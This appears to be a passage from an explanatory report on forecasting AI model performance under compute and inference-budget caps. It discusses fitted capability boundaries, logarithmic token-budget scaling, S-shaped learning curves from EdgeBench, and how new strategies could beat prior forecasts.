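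At 10²⁴ operations of pre-training compute, the estimated boundary is 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro. To test whether such curves hold for later models, Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to one period and checked it on the next. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of later scores below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is less strict than it may seem, because a two-point error can mean that 4% of later scores lie above the curve, twice the intended share. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

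The curves also stayed above the best observed scores on most benchmarks for newly evaluated models released between April 2024 and March 2026, with mathematics the main exception. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of these increases may come from training newer models of the same size on more text, so they do not measure progress at fixed compute.

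The stability of these boundaries does not show that a capped model's best score would be stable. The boundaries describe thousands of models with different weights under largely standard evaluation methods, whereas a regulator wants to know how one model would perform under many strategies. They also relate performance to training compute rather than an inference budget.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues warn that a new type of training recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at the same compute. They would fit a new curve if too many later models exceeded the current one. This is a sensible way to update a forecast, but it detects a change only after it has happened.

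Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, study agents with growing inference budgets, which is closer to the question of a cap. They explain why average success often rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. In their account, the number of tokens needed to succeed at each task falls within a fairly narrow range on a logarithmic scale, so the task's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as the budget grows.

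Many such curves can add up to a straight line. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and the number of tokens it needs for each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 100 million. Each tenfold increase in budget then adds 15 points. If testing stops at 10 million tokens, the score is 45% and the results so far lie on a straight line. Extending that line gives the correct score of 60% at 100 million tokens, but it wrongly gives 75% at a billion, because the agent cannot solve the remaining tasks.

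Looking at individual tasks can make some predictions possible with less compute. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, while the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But newer models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict from older models' results. The researchers conclude that evaluators still need to test with larger serial budgets.

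*EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar contrast between single tasks and averages. It ran models on 134 tasks, with three 12-hour trials for each combination of model and task. Individual learning curves varied widely, but their averages were smooth, and the same kind of S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time fitted all six families of tasks well. Such a curve can be written as

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

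where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β controls the steepness. If S_max is 60%, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 51% after 12 hours and 55% after 24. This is a reasonable forecast if the same agent keeps working in the same way. A new method could raise S_max or shorten t_mid, and data from the old method do not show by how much.

More samples from the same process are easier to predict because the earlier samples are representative of the later ones. If n strategies came at random from a fixed pool, and no two had equal scores, the chance that at least one of the next m would beat them all is

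m / (n + m).

After 20 strategies, another 20 would have a 50% chance of setting a new record. The formula does not give the size of the improvement, and real strategies do not come from a fixed pool. Researchers learn from failed methods, and new tools make new kinds of strategy possible. Two models could also give identical results with every strategy tried so far but respond very differently to one published next year, and no curve fitted to the existing results could predict that difference.

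An evaluator could measure how often forecasts of the best score fail when new kinds of methods appear. They could leave out a whole family of strategies, such as tree searches, predict the best score from the others, and check whether the omitted family scores higher than the prediction plus its margin. Repeating this for several families, models and tasks at a fixed budget would show how often the margin was too small. The test would still underestimate the risk if future methods differ from present ones more than the present ones differ from each other.
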